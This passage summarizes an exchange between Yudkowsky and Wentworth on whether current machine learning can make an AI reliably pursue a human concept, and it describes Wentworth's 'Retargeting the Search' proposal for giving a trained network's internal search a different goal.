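Yudkowsky also doubted that current machine learning methods could reliably make an AI pursue a human concept, even if the concept has a fairly short translation into the AI's terms. He guessed that this was the larger source of disagreement. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed on this point, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hoped for other approaches, such as Retargeting the Search, a proposal in which engineers would find the part of a trained network that searches for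 ways to reach a goal and give it a different goal.
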